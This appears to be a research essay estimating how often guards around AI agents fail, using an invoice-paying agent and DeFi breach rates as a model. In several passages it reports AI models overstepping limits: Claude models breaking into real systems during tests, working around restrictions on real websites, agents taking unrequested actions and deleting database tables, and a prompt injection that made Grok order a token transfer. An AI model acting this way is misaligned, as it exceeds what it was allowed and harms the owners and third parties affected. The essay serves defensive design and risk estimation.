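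*AIRGuard* (2026) compares instructions with code more directly. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time with no guard, 17% when the policy was in the prompt and 4% when a program enforced it. The study's measure of useful work stayed at 86% with the prompt but fell to 75% with the program.

A fixed policy can also miss unsafe requests. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, built a guard for agents that manage cloud computers. Its policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe requests, and a further check, which compared each action with the agent's stated reason for it, caught the remaining 7%. He and Yu designed both the guard and the benchmark, so the guard could do better or worse on requests they didn't think of.

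### Which rules a guard can enforce at all

A guard has to allow or block an action before it takes effect, based only on what has happened so far. Ideally, it would stop every violation of a rule and never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a guard can do both only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the guard has the memory and information to recognise that moment in advance.

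The invoice guard's daily limit meets both conditions. An agent breaks the limit with the payment that takes the day's total above $10,000, and the guard can identify that payment from its amount and the running total. For the same reason, a guard can enforce a rule that the agent must send nothing after its user withdraws permission.

A guard that can only allow or block can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent requests the payment, there is no confirmation yet, so the guard must either allow a payment that may never be confirmed or block one that the agent might have confirmed a minute later. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. Without such a system, a company could instead require confirmation before payment, which the guard can check.

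Other rules have the right form but take judgement to apply. An agent that emails personal information to an unapproved recipient breaks a rule at a definite moment, but no simple test identifies personal information in every email, so the guard has to rely on a fallible judge, often another model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients contain personal information, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The guard would block nine leaks and about 50 legitimate emails.

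A stricter judge would let fewer leaks through but block more legitimate emails. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors. Combining several judges can't improve on that trade-off unless doing so adds information.

Rules can also become too complicated to analyse. If a policy uses two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always work out whether the policy is trivial, meaning roughly that it permits everything or nothing. Spending caps avoid this problem if their running total only goes up. The invoice guard's cap works this way unless the company subtracts refunds from the total, which would take the cap outside the class of rules that Ray shows to be manageable.

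Ray also warns against judging a guard only by recordings of unguarded agents, because a refusal can change what an agent does next. In Uchibeke's data, for example, the 4,960 guarded trials at the level where the policy allowed no payments contained 9,385 refused requests, so agents often tried again after a refusal. All of the repeated requests failed too, but if the guard had had a gap, retrying would have given the agent several chances to find it.

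An agent can go beyond what its user asked even when its permissions are correctly enforced. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents given harmless tasks sometimes took actions nobody had requested. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. A permission list wouldn't necessarily stop these actions, because the agent may need the same permissions for its task.

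### Flaws in agents that people already use

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and used a US government database to confirm four patched flaws. One was in runc, a program that starts the isolated containers in which many agents run. The flaw could let a program escape its container, and every product built on runc inherited it, just as copies of Balancer's code inherited its rounding fault. Another flaw, in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, could let an attacker run commands.

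The other two were in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project before it works on the files. One flaw could let a project's code run before the user had answered. The other could cause Claude Code to send out data, including the user's access keys for Anthropic's models, before the user had confirmed. The rule was sensible, but Claude Code could fail to enforce it in time. The database rates the flaws 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

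Rashidi found two papers on a related problem, in which an agent checks a fact but acts after the fact has changed. The invoice guard would have this flaw if it checked a supplier's bank details in the morning and paid whatever account was on file in the afternoon. In one paper, several countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating flaws in widely used products, added a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event. The targets were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required contestants to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the product. They excluded attacks that only changed what a model wrote or that needed the product's protections to be off.

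Contestants demonstrated flaws in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. One earned $40,000 for a flaw in Codex, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that other people had already reported to the companies. These results are strong evidence that skilled people can find flaws in popular agents, but they don't give a failure rate, because contestants choose targets they expect to break.

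Policies can be weak even when the software that enforces them works. Many developers use a denylist, which blocks certain commands and permits everything else, so its author has to think of every dangerous command. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 denylists that developers had published on GitHub. An automated test found weaknesses in 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of gap. These figures don't measure how often anyone exploited the weaknesses.

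None of the enforcement mechanisms in Rashidi's review addresses such mistakes. Their designers assume the policy is correct and ask only whether the software enforces it. Rashidi argues that badly written policies may cause at least as much harm as enforcement failures. The airline experiment, with its faulty baggage gate, is one of the few measurements of this problem.

Rashidi also notes that designers of isolation and access controls usually test them against their own attacks. Uchibeke's contest is an exception because members of the public wrote the attacks. But they mostly tried to persuade a model, and a guard also needs to withstand attacks that exploit flaws in the software around the model, as contestants at Pwn2Own tried to do.

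### Sandboxes that run on old software

A sandbox product usually relies on an engine, a separate program that does the isolating. When the engine's developers fix a flaw, users are protected only after the product adopts the new version. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products in May 2026. When the people who found a flaw had coordinated with the engine's developers, the fix generally came out on the day the flaw became public. The products took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt the fixes.

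The delay depended mostly on how each product chose its engine version. gVisor develops its own engine, so it has no delay. Microsandbox updates its engine every one to three months. Arrakis had last updated its engine in February 2025, and the self-hosted version of E2B had used the same engine release for 399 days. E2B doesn't reveal which engine version its hosted service runs. An old engine lacks all the fixes released after it, though it isn't necessarily vulnerable to every new flaw.

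The five engines had 11 published flaws in the two years to May 2026. Seven of them could at least potentially let a program inside the sandbox affect the host machine. Two of the seven were in Firecracker, which E2B uses, and one was in Cloud Hypervisor, which Arrakis uses. All three became public in 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe the Firecracker flaws as the first of this kind in that engine, but their own history of Firecracker includes an earlier flaw that was potentially as serious.

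Microsandbox's engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it as the safest. They found no evidence that its developers regularly run automated tests with random inputs, and no academic study of its security. With so little scrutiny, the lack of published flaws is weak evidence that libkrun has none.

A well-maintained engine can also run with weak settings. The fifth product, Daytona, starts its sandboxes in a privileged mode that switches off several standard protections, and users can't restore them without changing Daytona's code. The study measured properties like these in a default installation and didn't count breaches, so it doesn't show how often any of the five products fails in use.

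### Bankr and Grok: an output taken as an order

In May 2026 a wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok lost about $174,000 in tokens because no guard checked the instructions Grok passed to Bankr, the service that carried out the wallet's transactions. Hacken reports that an attacker unlocked the wallet's permission to make transfers and then used a prompt injection to make Grok write a transfer instruction. Bankr's system treated the text as an authorised order and sent three billion tokens. The attacker returned them within minutes.

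Nothing checked where the instruction came from or whether anyone entitled to give it had done so. The account gives no indication that anyone stole a key or broke the code that moved the tokens. KelpDAO's bridge failed in a similar way when it accepted one false message and released tokens. A company would repeat the mistake if its invoice guard treated "approved" in another agent's email as a manager's approval.

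The Open Agent Passport might not have filled this gap. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that the system verifies the agent's passport but not the person behind each message. If Grok's passport had allowed the transfer, the guard would have approved it whoever prompted it. A list of permitted recipients or a cap on each transfer could still have prevented or limited the loss. *aiAuthZ* addresses the gap more directly by proposing to check the human sender's identity on every message.

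Hacken calls the theft the first in which a malicious instruction made an agent move funds on a blockchain. But the same report describes an April 2026 study of routers, which are services that pass messages between an agent and its model. Some routers inserted malicious instructions into tool calls, and in at least one case this drained a wallet. A guard placed after the router could still reject a forbidden payee, but it could not detect that the router had altered a request if the altered version was still permitted.

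### Test environments connected to the internet

Some of the clearest failures in 2026 involved sandboxes that weren't closed. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environments to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

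Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also faults the models. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. But a sandbox should hold even when a model behaves badly, and here the network isolation wasn't in force, so the models didn't have to defeat it. Checking before each test that an outside address couldn't be reached would probably have exposed the mistake.

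In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Public records can easily miss mistakes in settings. Security teams track software flaws through CVE, a public catalogue. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, point out that a dangerous combination of settings gets no CVE entry if every component works as its maker intended.

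A paper by employees of a security firm describes three developers who had turned off approval requests for their coding agents because the interruptions slowed them down. The agents could also reach the company's live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables from them during ordinary debugging. The company lost nothing and recorded no incident, because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to delete them. But none of the controls would have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one. The underlying records have not been released, so the case illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

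### The missing denominator

No published loss record for agent guards seems to include both the number of guards in use and the number that failed. Landsman and colleagues had both counts for DeFi protocols, but the evidence on agent guards consists of experiments, reports of flaws and individual incidents.

Some of the sources have denominators, such as Uchibeke's 69,297 trials and the 1,709 denylists. But the first counts attempts in a simulation and the second counts lists with a weakness, so neither gives the chance that a guard will fail during a year of use. Companies also publish little about their own systems. He and Yu cite a 2025 survey of 30 agents in use, which found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

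The public cases can still show whether the faults known from DeFi also occur in agent guards. The table shows how strong the evidence is that each type of fault occurs, but not how often it occurs.

| Class of fault in DeFi | Counterpart in an agent guard | Public example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors inside reviewed code | A bug in the guard or sandbox | Two patched flaws in Claude Code; entries at Pwn2Own | Strong for bugs, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone had reviewed the faulty code |
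| Later changes and old versions | A sandbox built on an outdated engine | Arrakis, more than 471 days behind | Strong for the delay; no known breach |
| Settings | An open network connection, or approvals switched off | Anthropic's test environments | Strong; the company's own account of four real intrusions |
| False inputs | A guard that accepts an instruction or fact without checking its source | Bankr and Grok | Moderate; one public case with a clear cause |
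| Keys and signers | An attacker obtains the agent's credentials | A patched flaw that could leak Claude Code users' access keys | Moderate; a confirmed flaw, but no reported theft |
| Compilers and other tools | A service between the agent and its model alters requests | The study of routers | Limited; Hacken summarises it only briefly |
| Errors in the specification | A rule that blocks or permits the wrong actions | The airline's baggage gate; weak denylists | Strong in tests; no known loss |

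## Carrying the DeFi rate over to a guard around an AI agent

Nobody has measured how often guards around AI agents fail in use, so an estimate for the invoice agent has to start from the DeFi rate and adjust it. About 5% of audited protocols suffered a breach, or 6% on CoinGecko's figures. The estimate starts from 6% to be cautious. That rate covers breaches of every kind over about two years of deployment.

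### How the conditions differ

The invoice guard operates under different conditions from a smart contract, and at least eight of the differences could change the estimate.

| Condition | Smart contract | Invoice guard | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Anyone | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads | Lower |
| Reward | Up to everything the contract holds | Usually $10,000 a day, rarely $2 million | Slightly lower |
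| Code | Usually public | Private, but often built from public components | Lower |
| Undoing an action | Rarely possible | A bank can sometimes recall a payment | Smaller loss; similar chance of failure |
| Attempts | Whenever somebody chooses to attack | Every payment request, including retries | Higher |
| Changes | Occasional, and visible on the blockchain | Frequent, and often unreviewed | Higher |
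| Rules | Mostly about amounts and permissions | Exact about the limit, silent on whether a bill is genuine | Higher |
| Shared components | Copied code and libraries | Guards and sandboxes that many companies use | Unclear for one company; worse for a supplier |

A stranger can call a smart contract directly, but to reach the invoice guard they have to email the company and get the agent to request a forbidden payment. The models in Uchibeke's experiments seldom made such requests, even without a guard. But a company that pays invoices has to accept emails from outsiders, so it has many potential attackers. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger payments. The agent can also cause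 a breach without an outsider, as in the cases where Claude worked around restrictions on real websites.

The reward is closer to DeFi's than it looks. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI models could exploit smart contracts and found that the takings depended mainly on how much a contract held, not on how complex it was. The company's $2 million is about six times what the median protocol held a day after launch. Even with the daily limit working, a thief who went unnoticed for three days could take $30,000, which is not far below the $49,000 median profit from 539 real attacks that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied in *CyberChainBench*. But a thief who steals by bank transfer needs an account to receive the money, and a bank can freeze that account.

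Private code makes an attack harder to prepare. An attacker can copy the state of the blockchain and rehearse a theft from a smart contract until it works. An attacker targeting the invoice guard would have to practise on the live system, where every refused payment can leave a record. But hiding the source code is only a partial defence. Of the 541 attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, 116 (21%) hit contracts for which only the bytecode was public. Xiao and colleagues expect AI agents to get better at reverse engineering, and doubt that private software will go unstudied for long. Keeping code private also prevents outside researchers from examining it and reporting flaws for a reward.

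Frequent attempts matter most when a fault depends on an unusual combination of events. A busy agent is more likely to trigger such a fault by accident, and an agent that tries again after a refusal gets several chances to do so. The number of ordinary payments makes little difference if only a deliberate attacker would trigger the fault.

Frequent changes are probably a bigger problem. Most DeFi breaches come soon after launch, and changes to existing designs introduced the faults at Euler, Cetus and Balancer. Hacken argues that a new prompt, model version or tool description is a security change and should get the same review as new code. A company that updates its agent every month would then need 24 reviews in two years. If it skipped them, it would soon be running a system that nobody had reviewed as a whole.

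The invoice guard's rules are unusually exact for a guard around an agent, because they concern a list and a sum. An agent that answers customers' emails would need rules about personal information or unfair promises, which are much harder to write as code. Its owner should therefore adjust the DeFi rate upward by more than the invoice agent's owner does.

For a single company, a popular component could be safer than a home-made one because more people have examined it, but it is also more valuable to an attacker. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5 used a flaw to take $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also attacking other contracts that the flaw affected. A supplier with 10,000 customers, each with a 6% chance of failure, should expect an average of 600 failures. If every failure would come from the same fault, however, the supplier has a 94% chance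 of no failures and a 6% chance of 10,000.

### Why 6% could be much too high or much too low

The best argument for a lower figure is that DeFi, with its public code and irreversible payments, is close to the worst environment for a guard. The invoice guard is private and sits behind a model that refuses most bad requests. It also has only two main rules, whereas Euler and Balancer failed because of interactions among many functions.

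However, simplicity helps only with faults in the code. Depending on the study, between 11% and 42% of breaches of audited protocols came through code that auditors had reviewed. If the invoice guard were so simple that no breach ever came through its reviewed code, its chance of failure would still be between 3.5% and 5.3%. The chance would be much lower only if the company had fewer stolen passwords, wrong settings and false inputs than a DeFi protocol, which may be the case if few people try to attack it.

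The best argument for a higher figure is that many of the small protocols in the DeFi data may have survived because nobody seriously tried to rob them. The invoice guard also depends on more outside systems than many contracts do, including the company's email, supplier records and bank, and the program that runs the agent. A breach could start in any of them. Failures are also harder to notice, because a payment on a forged bill in an approved supplier's name could look like ordinary business for months, whereas a theft from a contract appears on a public ledger.

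The DeFi rate is also going out of date. It comes from protocols launched between 2020 and January 2025, when finding a flaw usually took a specialist days or weeks.

### The falling cost of finding flaws

Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models attacked simulated copies of the contracts and together exploited 207 (51%). Models might have read about the older attacks during training, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 56% of these, up from 2% for AI agents a year earlier.

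These percentages aren't failure rates, because the benchmark contains only contracts that somebody had already broken. Xiao and colleagues came closer to a failure rate by running two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

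The models found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, a rate of 0.07%, far below 6%. But they ran only once on each contract and must have missed some flaws, and they checked only code, not keys or settings.

Newer models do much better. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploits came to light after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts per contract and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. Much of the total probably came from Truebit, where the real attacker took $26.4 million.

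Xiao and colleagues found that the money taken in exploits doubled every 1.3 months, and Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time for recent models at 0.7 months. These figures depend heavily on a few high-value targets, since two flaws accounted for 92% of the money in the earlier test. The number of contracts exploited is a better guide to how often a guard might fail.

EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 117 flaws from 40 audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenAI notes that widely used contracts often receive more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit.

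In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) suspected that the models had seen some of the answers, because about 36 of the 40 code collections predated August 2025. They assembled 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but the five agents that attempted the thefts failed in all 110 attempts.

This result no longer describes the best models, since Mythos Preview succeeded 12 times out of 12 in results reported two months later. Part of the difference may come from the tests. SCONE-bench gives agents the contract's source code and a large starting balance, while the agents tested by Peng and colleagues had to gather more of what they needed.

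In June 2026, Huang and colleagues reported results from 200 attacks on real contracts. They told an agent running GPT-5.5 which function was faulty, and it obtained on average 43.7% of the real attacker's profit, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. When it had to locate and classify the flaw itself, it scored 37.5%.

For the invoice agent, these results mostly weaken the argument that a small company is safe because it isn't worth a specialist's time. In Xiao and colleagues' scan, each new flaw cost about $1,738 to find, a small fraction of $30,000. But attackers' costs are this low only when they have the code and a copy to practise on. They have neither if the guard is fully private, though much of that protection is lost if it is built from public components.

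### Whether AI drove the losses of 2026

*AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes more than $1.1 billion of DeFi losses in one year to attackers using AI. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, and the OECD cautions against presenting it as an official view. Its figure is about as large as all DeFi losses in the year to June 2026, which come to roughly $1.1 billion in Hacken's quarterly totals. About half of that came from Drift and KelpDAO, where the attackers deceived staff and tampered with servers. AI might have helped them, but the published accounts don't show that it did.

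Hacken found no exploit in the second quarter of 2026 that investigators had traced to AI with forensic evidence. It describes the supposed link between new models and the number of attacks as speculation. AI may still have played a part without leaving evidence, because a blockchain records what an attacker did but not how they found the flaw. Hacken accepts that attackers already use models for phishing, for finding known flaws in deployed contracts and for writing exploits faster.

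PeckShield, another security firm, recorded 16 hacks in January 2026, about 40 in each month from April to June, and a record 50 in August, according to figures cited by zkSecurity. August's losses were $136 million, half of July's. This is indirect evidence that flaws have become easier to find, because we would then expect more attacks that each steal less money. CertiK (2026) also suggests that attackers are systematically going back to old code, a tedious job that suits AI.

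zkSecurity, which sells AI-assisted auditing, describes attacks on smaller projects as growing "exponentially". PeckShield's figures show a jump in April followed by little change until June, and better tracking of small thefts could explain some of the rise. Even so, the monthly count tripled in seven months. If attacks on each protocol have become three times as frequent, the DeFi rate from earlier years is too low by the same factor.

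### What defenders gain from the same tools

Developers can use the same models to check their code before an attacker does. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes how the firm Dedaub had AI agents repeat eight of its old audits without seeing the reports. The original auditors had found 61 serious bugs. In the six projects written in Solidity, the typical agent found 45% of these bugs in autumn 2026, up from 23% in June. Across all eight projects, the agents together found 32 of the 61, plus 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed.

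The auditors had found 32 of the 48 serious bugs that the agents found, so a rough estimate is that human auditors overlook a third of serious bugs. They had caught 17 of the 19 rated critical or high, but only 15 of the 29 rated medium. The true share they catch is probably lower, because bugs that are easy for agents to find are likely to be easy for people too. The sample is small and the firm was assessing its own work, but the result fits the breach at Balancer, where auditors had noticed the weakness but couldn't tell how serious it was.

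An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find all the serious ones and repair them without breaking anything else. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the GPT-5.5 agent succeeded at only 23.4% of repairs. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent stopped the original attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its repairs also let all the legitimate transactions through. DeFi developers also often can't install a repair, because 388 of the 541 contracts in the benchmark had no upgrade mechanism.

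A company with a private guard is better placed because it can replace faulty code the same day, and outsiders may not have the code to search. In Dedaub's test, asking a leading model to audit 10,000 lines with a single prompt cost between $13 and $22, so checking a 500-line guard would cost about a dollar. The company could afford to do this after every change, but someone would have to work out which reported bugs were real.

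AI review has a modest effect on the overall estimate. If it prevented 45% of breaches through reviewed code and no others, the starting rate would fall from 6% to between 4.9% and 5.7%.

### The estimate for the invoice agent

Multiplying the starting rate by 0.3, 1 and 3 gives a 1.8%, 6% or 18% chance of failure over the deployment. These multipliers are judgements. Multiplying together separate numbers for each of the eight differences would count some effects twice. For example, secret code is one reason a private guard has fewer potential attackers.

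The multipliers of 0.3 and 3 roughly match how the breach rates of mature and newly launched DeFi protocols compare with the overall rate. If constant changes kept a guard at the rate of newly launched protocols, about 0.65% a month, its chance of a breach over two years would be about 15%, or three times the overall rate of 4.9%. At the rate of mature protocols, about 0.05% a month, it would be 1.2%, or a quarter of the overall rate.

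The size of the loss depends on whether the daily limit still works. Suppose that in nine failures out of ten, the guard pays someone it shouldn't but the limit holds, and the company notices after three days. It loses at most $30,000. In the tenth, the same failure also defeats the limit, and the whole $2 million goes at once. With a 6% chance of failure, the expected loss is:

0.06 × (0.9 × $30,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000) = 0.06 × $227,000 ≈ $13,600

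The rare case contributes $200,000 of the $227,000, or 88%. Over the deployment, the company has a 94% chance of losing nothing, a 5.4% chance of losing $30,000 and a 0.6% chance of losing $2 million.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they are.

| Assumption | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $13,600 |
| Chance of failure is 1.8% | $4,100 |
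| Chance of failure is 18% | $40,900 |
| One failure in 100 defeats the daily limit | $3,000 |
| One failure in three defeats the daily limit | $41,200 |
| Detection takes one day | $12,500 |
| Detection takes 30 days | $28,200 |
| The account holds $100,000 | $2,200 |

Cutting the detection time from three days to one saves only about 8%, because in the worst case the money is gone before anyone can react. But if detection takes 30 days, the thief steals $300,000 without ever exceeding the limit.

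The share of failures that defeat the limit matters as much as the chance of failure, and there is even less evidence for it. One in ten may be too low, since 32% of breaches in Beyer's data had human causes, such as stolen keys and phishing. If a third of the invoice guard's failures began with the theft of a password that could change both the payee list and the limit, the expected loss would be about $41,000. One in 100 is plausible only if the limit is well separated from the rest of the guard, for example because the bank enforces it.

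Uncertainty about the chance of failure also raises the expected loss. If the company considers 1.8%, 6% and 18% equally likely, the average is 8.6%, because 18% is much further above 6% than 1.8% is below it. The expected loss is then about $19,500, up from $13,600 at 6%.

The estimate is about $900 if the assumptions about the chance of failure and the limit are both favourable, and about $124,000 if both are unfavourable. With a range that wide, the company shouldn't treat $13,600 as a budget figure. The calculation is more useful for showing that the company should first look for anything that could defeat the payee list and the limit together.

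### Why clean tests don't replace the estimate

The company might prefer to test its own guard instead of using the DeFi rate. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get a forbidden payment through and never succeed. By the 3/n rule that Uchibeke used, the guard could still fail on as many as 0.3% of attempts. At that failure rate, the chance that it would block all 1,000 attempts is (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5%.

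A rate of 0.3% would be far too high for this agent. At 20 payment requests per working day, it makes about 10,000 requests in two years. If each had a 0.3% chance of failure, the company should expect about 30 failures. To show in this way that the chance of even one failure in those two years is below 6%, the company would need about 500,000 trials without a failure.

Even half a million trials would help only if they resembled real use. The calculation treats each trial as an independent draw with the same chance of failure. That can be a reasonable approximation for an AI model that judges requests, because its answers vary. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a test 1,000 times is no more informative than running it once. Its reliability depends on whether it wrongly allows any request and whether somebody finds that request.

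Suppose the guard misreads amounts written in a rare format that appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary invoices. A test with 1,000 ordinary invoices would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, but an attacker who knew about it would use that format every time. Cetus's faulty check would likewise have passed every test that used deposits of ordinary size.

Successful everyday use is weak evidence for the same reason. Hacken cites a count of 24 million payments by software agents in the second quarter of 2026 and describes only a couple of drained agent wallets. But nobody knows how many of those payments involved an attempted theft, how many passed through a guard, or how many thefts went unreported.

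A clean result is more informative when testers behave like attackers instead of ordinary users, which they can do, but they represent only the attackers of their time. The share of bugs found by the typical agent in Mansouri's study nearly doubled within a few months, so a guard that withstood the agents of June 2026 could still have flaws that the agents of November would find. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem with benchmarks, which no longer capture how the strongest models behave in realistic settings.

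zkSecurity goes further and calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. That is too strong, because the flaws that developers repaired after the audit remain repaired. But the auditors' failure to find anything else becomes weaker evidence as attackers improve. A recent clean test can justify a lower multiplier for the kinds of attack that the testers tried. It gives the company no reason to lower its estimate for stolen passwords or later changes if nobody tested for them.

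## Designing for a guard that will sometimes fail

The invoice guard's chance of failing over two years could be anywhere from 1.8% to 18%. Its designer can try to lower that chance, but has much more control over how much money a failure loses, so the measures that limit the loss come first.

### Limit what the agent can reach

The agent needs only enough of the $2 million to pay the day's invoices. Suppose the company gives it a separate account, which the bank tops up to $10,000 each morning. If the guard fails completely and nobody notices for three days, the company loses at most $30,000. At a 6% chance of failure, the expected loss is 0.06 × $30,000, or $1,800, compared with $13,600 when the agent can reach all the money, even though the guard is no more reliable.

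This measure works against every class of fault, including those nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on why the guard failed.

In the largest theft on record, attackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, most of it within about 20 minutes. They emptied its internet-connected wallets, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Binance's first findings, reported in Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026), point to an engineer's compromised laptop and unauthorised withdrawal requests, with no sign of leaked wallet keys. No audited contract failed here, but the loss could be that large only because one system had access to so much money.

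A bridge or lender has to keep deposits where its code can pay them out, so DeFi developers can't reduce the amount at risk very far. An agent's owner usually can, by giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. This is somewhat inconvenient, because a person has to pay any invoice above $10,000. The separate account offers no protection if the agent can order its own top-ups.

### Cap amounts and rates

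A cap on each day's payments limits the loss even when the account holds more. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, estimate how much such caps would have saved in 72 bridge breaches from June 2021 to July 2026, which had losses of $3.52 billion. They use this upper limit on the loss:

largest loss = the smaller of V and C + r × t

V is the total value at risk, C is the allowance available when the attack starts, r is the rate at which the allowance refills, and t is the time until somebody stops all payments. If the allowance is $1 million and refills at $1 million a day, and somebody stops all payments after one hour, the limit is $1 million plus about $42,000 of refill, or about $1.04 million. KelpDAO's $292 million loss and Ronin's loss would both have fallen to that amount.

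The cap and the stop reduce total losses across the 65 simulated breaches to $123 million. If each breach had cost at most $1.04 million, the total couldn't exceed $68 million. Some breaches must therefore have cost more, perhaps because a bridge had several exits with separate allowances or because money left by a route the cap didn't cover.

Ahmadvand and colleagues also report a 105-fold reduction, to $33 million, but that figure assumes preventive controls always work. The reduction falls to 18-fold with an allowance of $5 million and a stop after a day. The simulation also leaves out delays for customers, many of whom would have to wait if a bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars released only $1 million a day. The researchers' scoring system gives its top mark to any cap of up to 5% of a bridge's assets per day, or $14.6 million for a bridge holding $292 million.

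Caps reduce losses from code errors, false inputs and stolen keys, unless the attacker can raise the cap. They also have to cover every way money can leave. In nine of the 36 code-fault breaches that caused losses, attackers spent money through permissions that users had given a contract earlier, so a cap on ordinary transfers would not have applied. The invoice agent's company should count bank transfers, card payments and refunds towards one total. Ideally the bank enforces the limit, so that a fault in the guard can't remove it.

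A cap is less useful when a single action does all the harm. One email can leak an entire customer list, and one command can delete a database. The designer then has to rely more on limiting the agent's access and on the next measure.

### Delay what nobody can undo

Attackers who gain control of a bridge often change its owner, signers or code and then empty it. Ahmadvand and colleagues know the timing in seven such cases, and in four of them the theft followed within an hour of the change. At DIMO, the theft came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade, too soon for anyone to read an alert and act on it. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate. In the simulation, a 48-hour wait combined with an emergency stop let defenders cancel the change in six breaches. Drift's multisig had no such delay.

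Delays mainly protect against stolen passwords and bad settings. For the invoice guard, the two most dangerous changes are adding a payee and raising the daily limit. The company could delay both by two days and notify two people through a channel that the administrator's account can't switch off. The delay won't prevent a theft unless at least one of them reads the message.

The delay would also hold up urgent repairs. An emergency bypass would avoid this, but an attacker could use it too, and Ahmadvand and colleagues treat a timelock with such a bypass as no delay at all. A safer exception is to let changes that tighten the rules, such as removing a payee, take effect immediately. Payments can follow a similar pattern, with the first payment to a new supplier held for two days and later ones sent without delay.

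### Add a second check that fails for different reasons

Suppose the company adds a second guard that also has a 6% chance of failing, and money can leave wrongly only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%.

Now suppose that 20% of each guard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as the theft of a password that controls them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its probability is 0.2 × 0.06, or 1.2%. Each guard also has a 4.8% chance of failing independently, so the chance that both do is 0.048 × 0.048, or about 0.23%. The total chance that both guards fail is about 1.4%, four times the figure for independent guards.

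| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both guards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36% |
| 10% | 0.89% |
| 20% | 1.43% |
| 50% | 3.09% |
| All | 6% |

When the common share is 20%, the common cause accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. A third guard exposed to the same cause would lower the total only from 1.43% to 1.21%, while halving the common share would lower it to 0.89%. Removing common causes probably lowers risk by more than this calculation shows, because two unrelated failures have to overlap in time to let money out, and someone may notice and repair the first before the second occurs.

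In the invoice example, adding a second guard would cut the expected loss from $13,600 to about $3,200 if 20% of each guard's failures came from causes common to both, or to about $800 if the guards failed independently.

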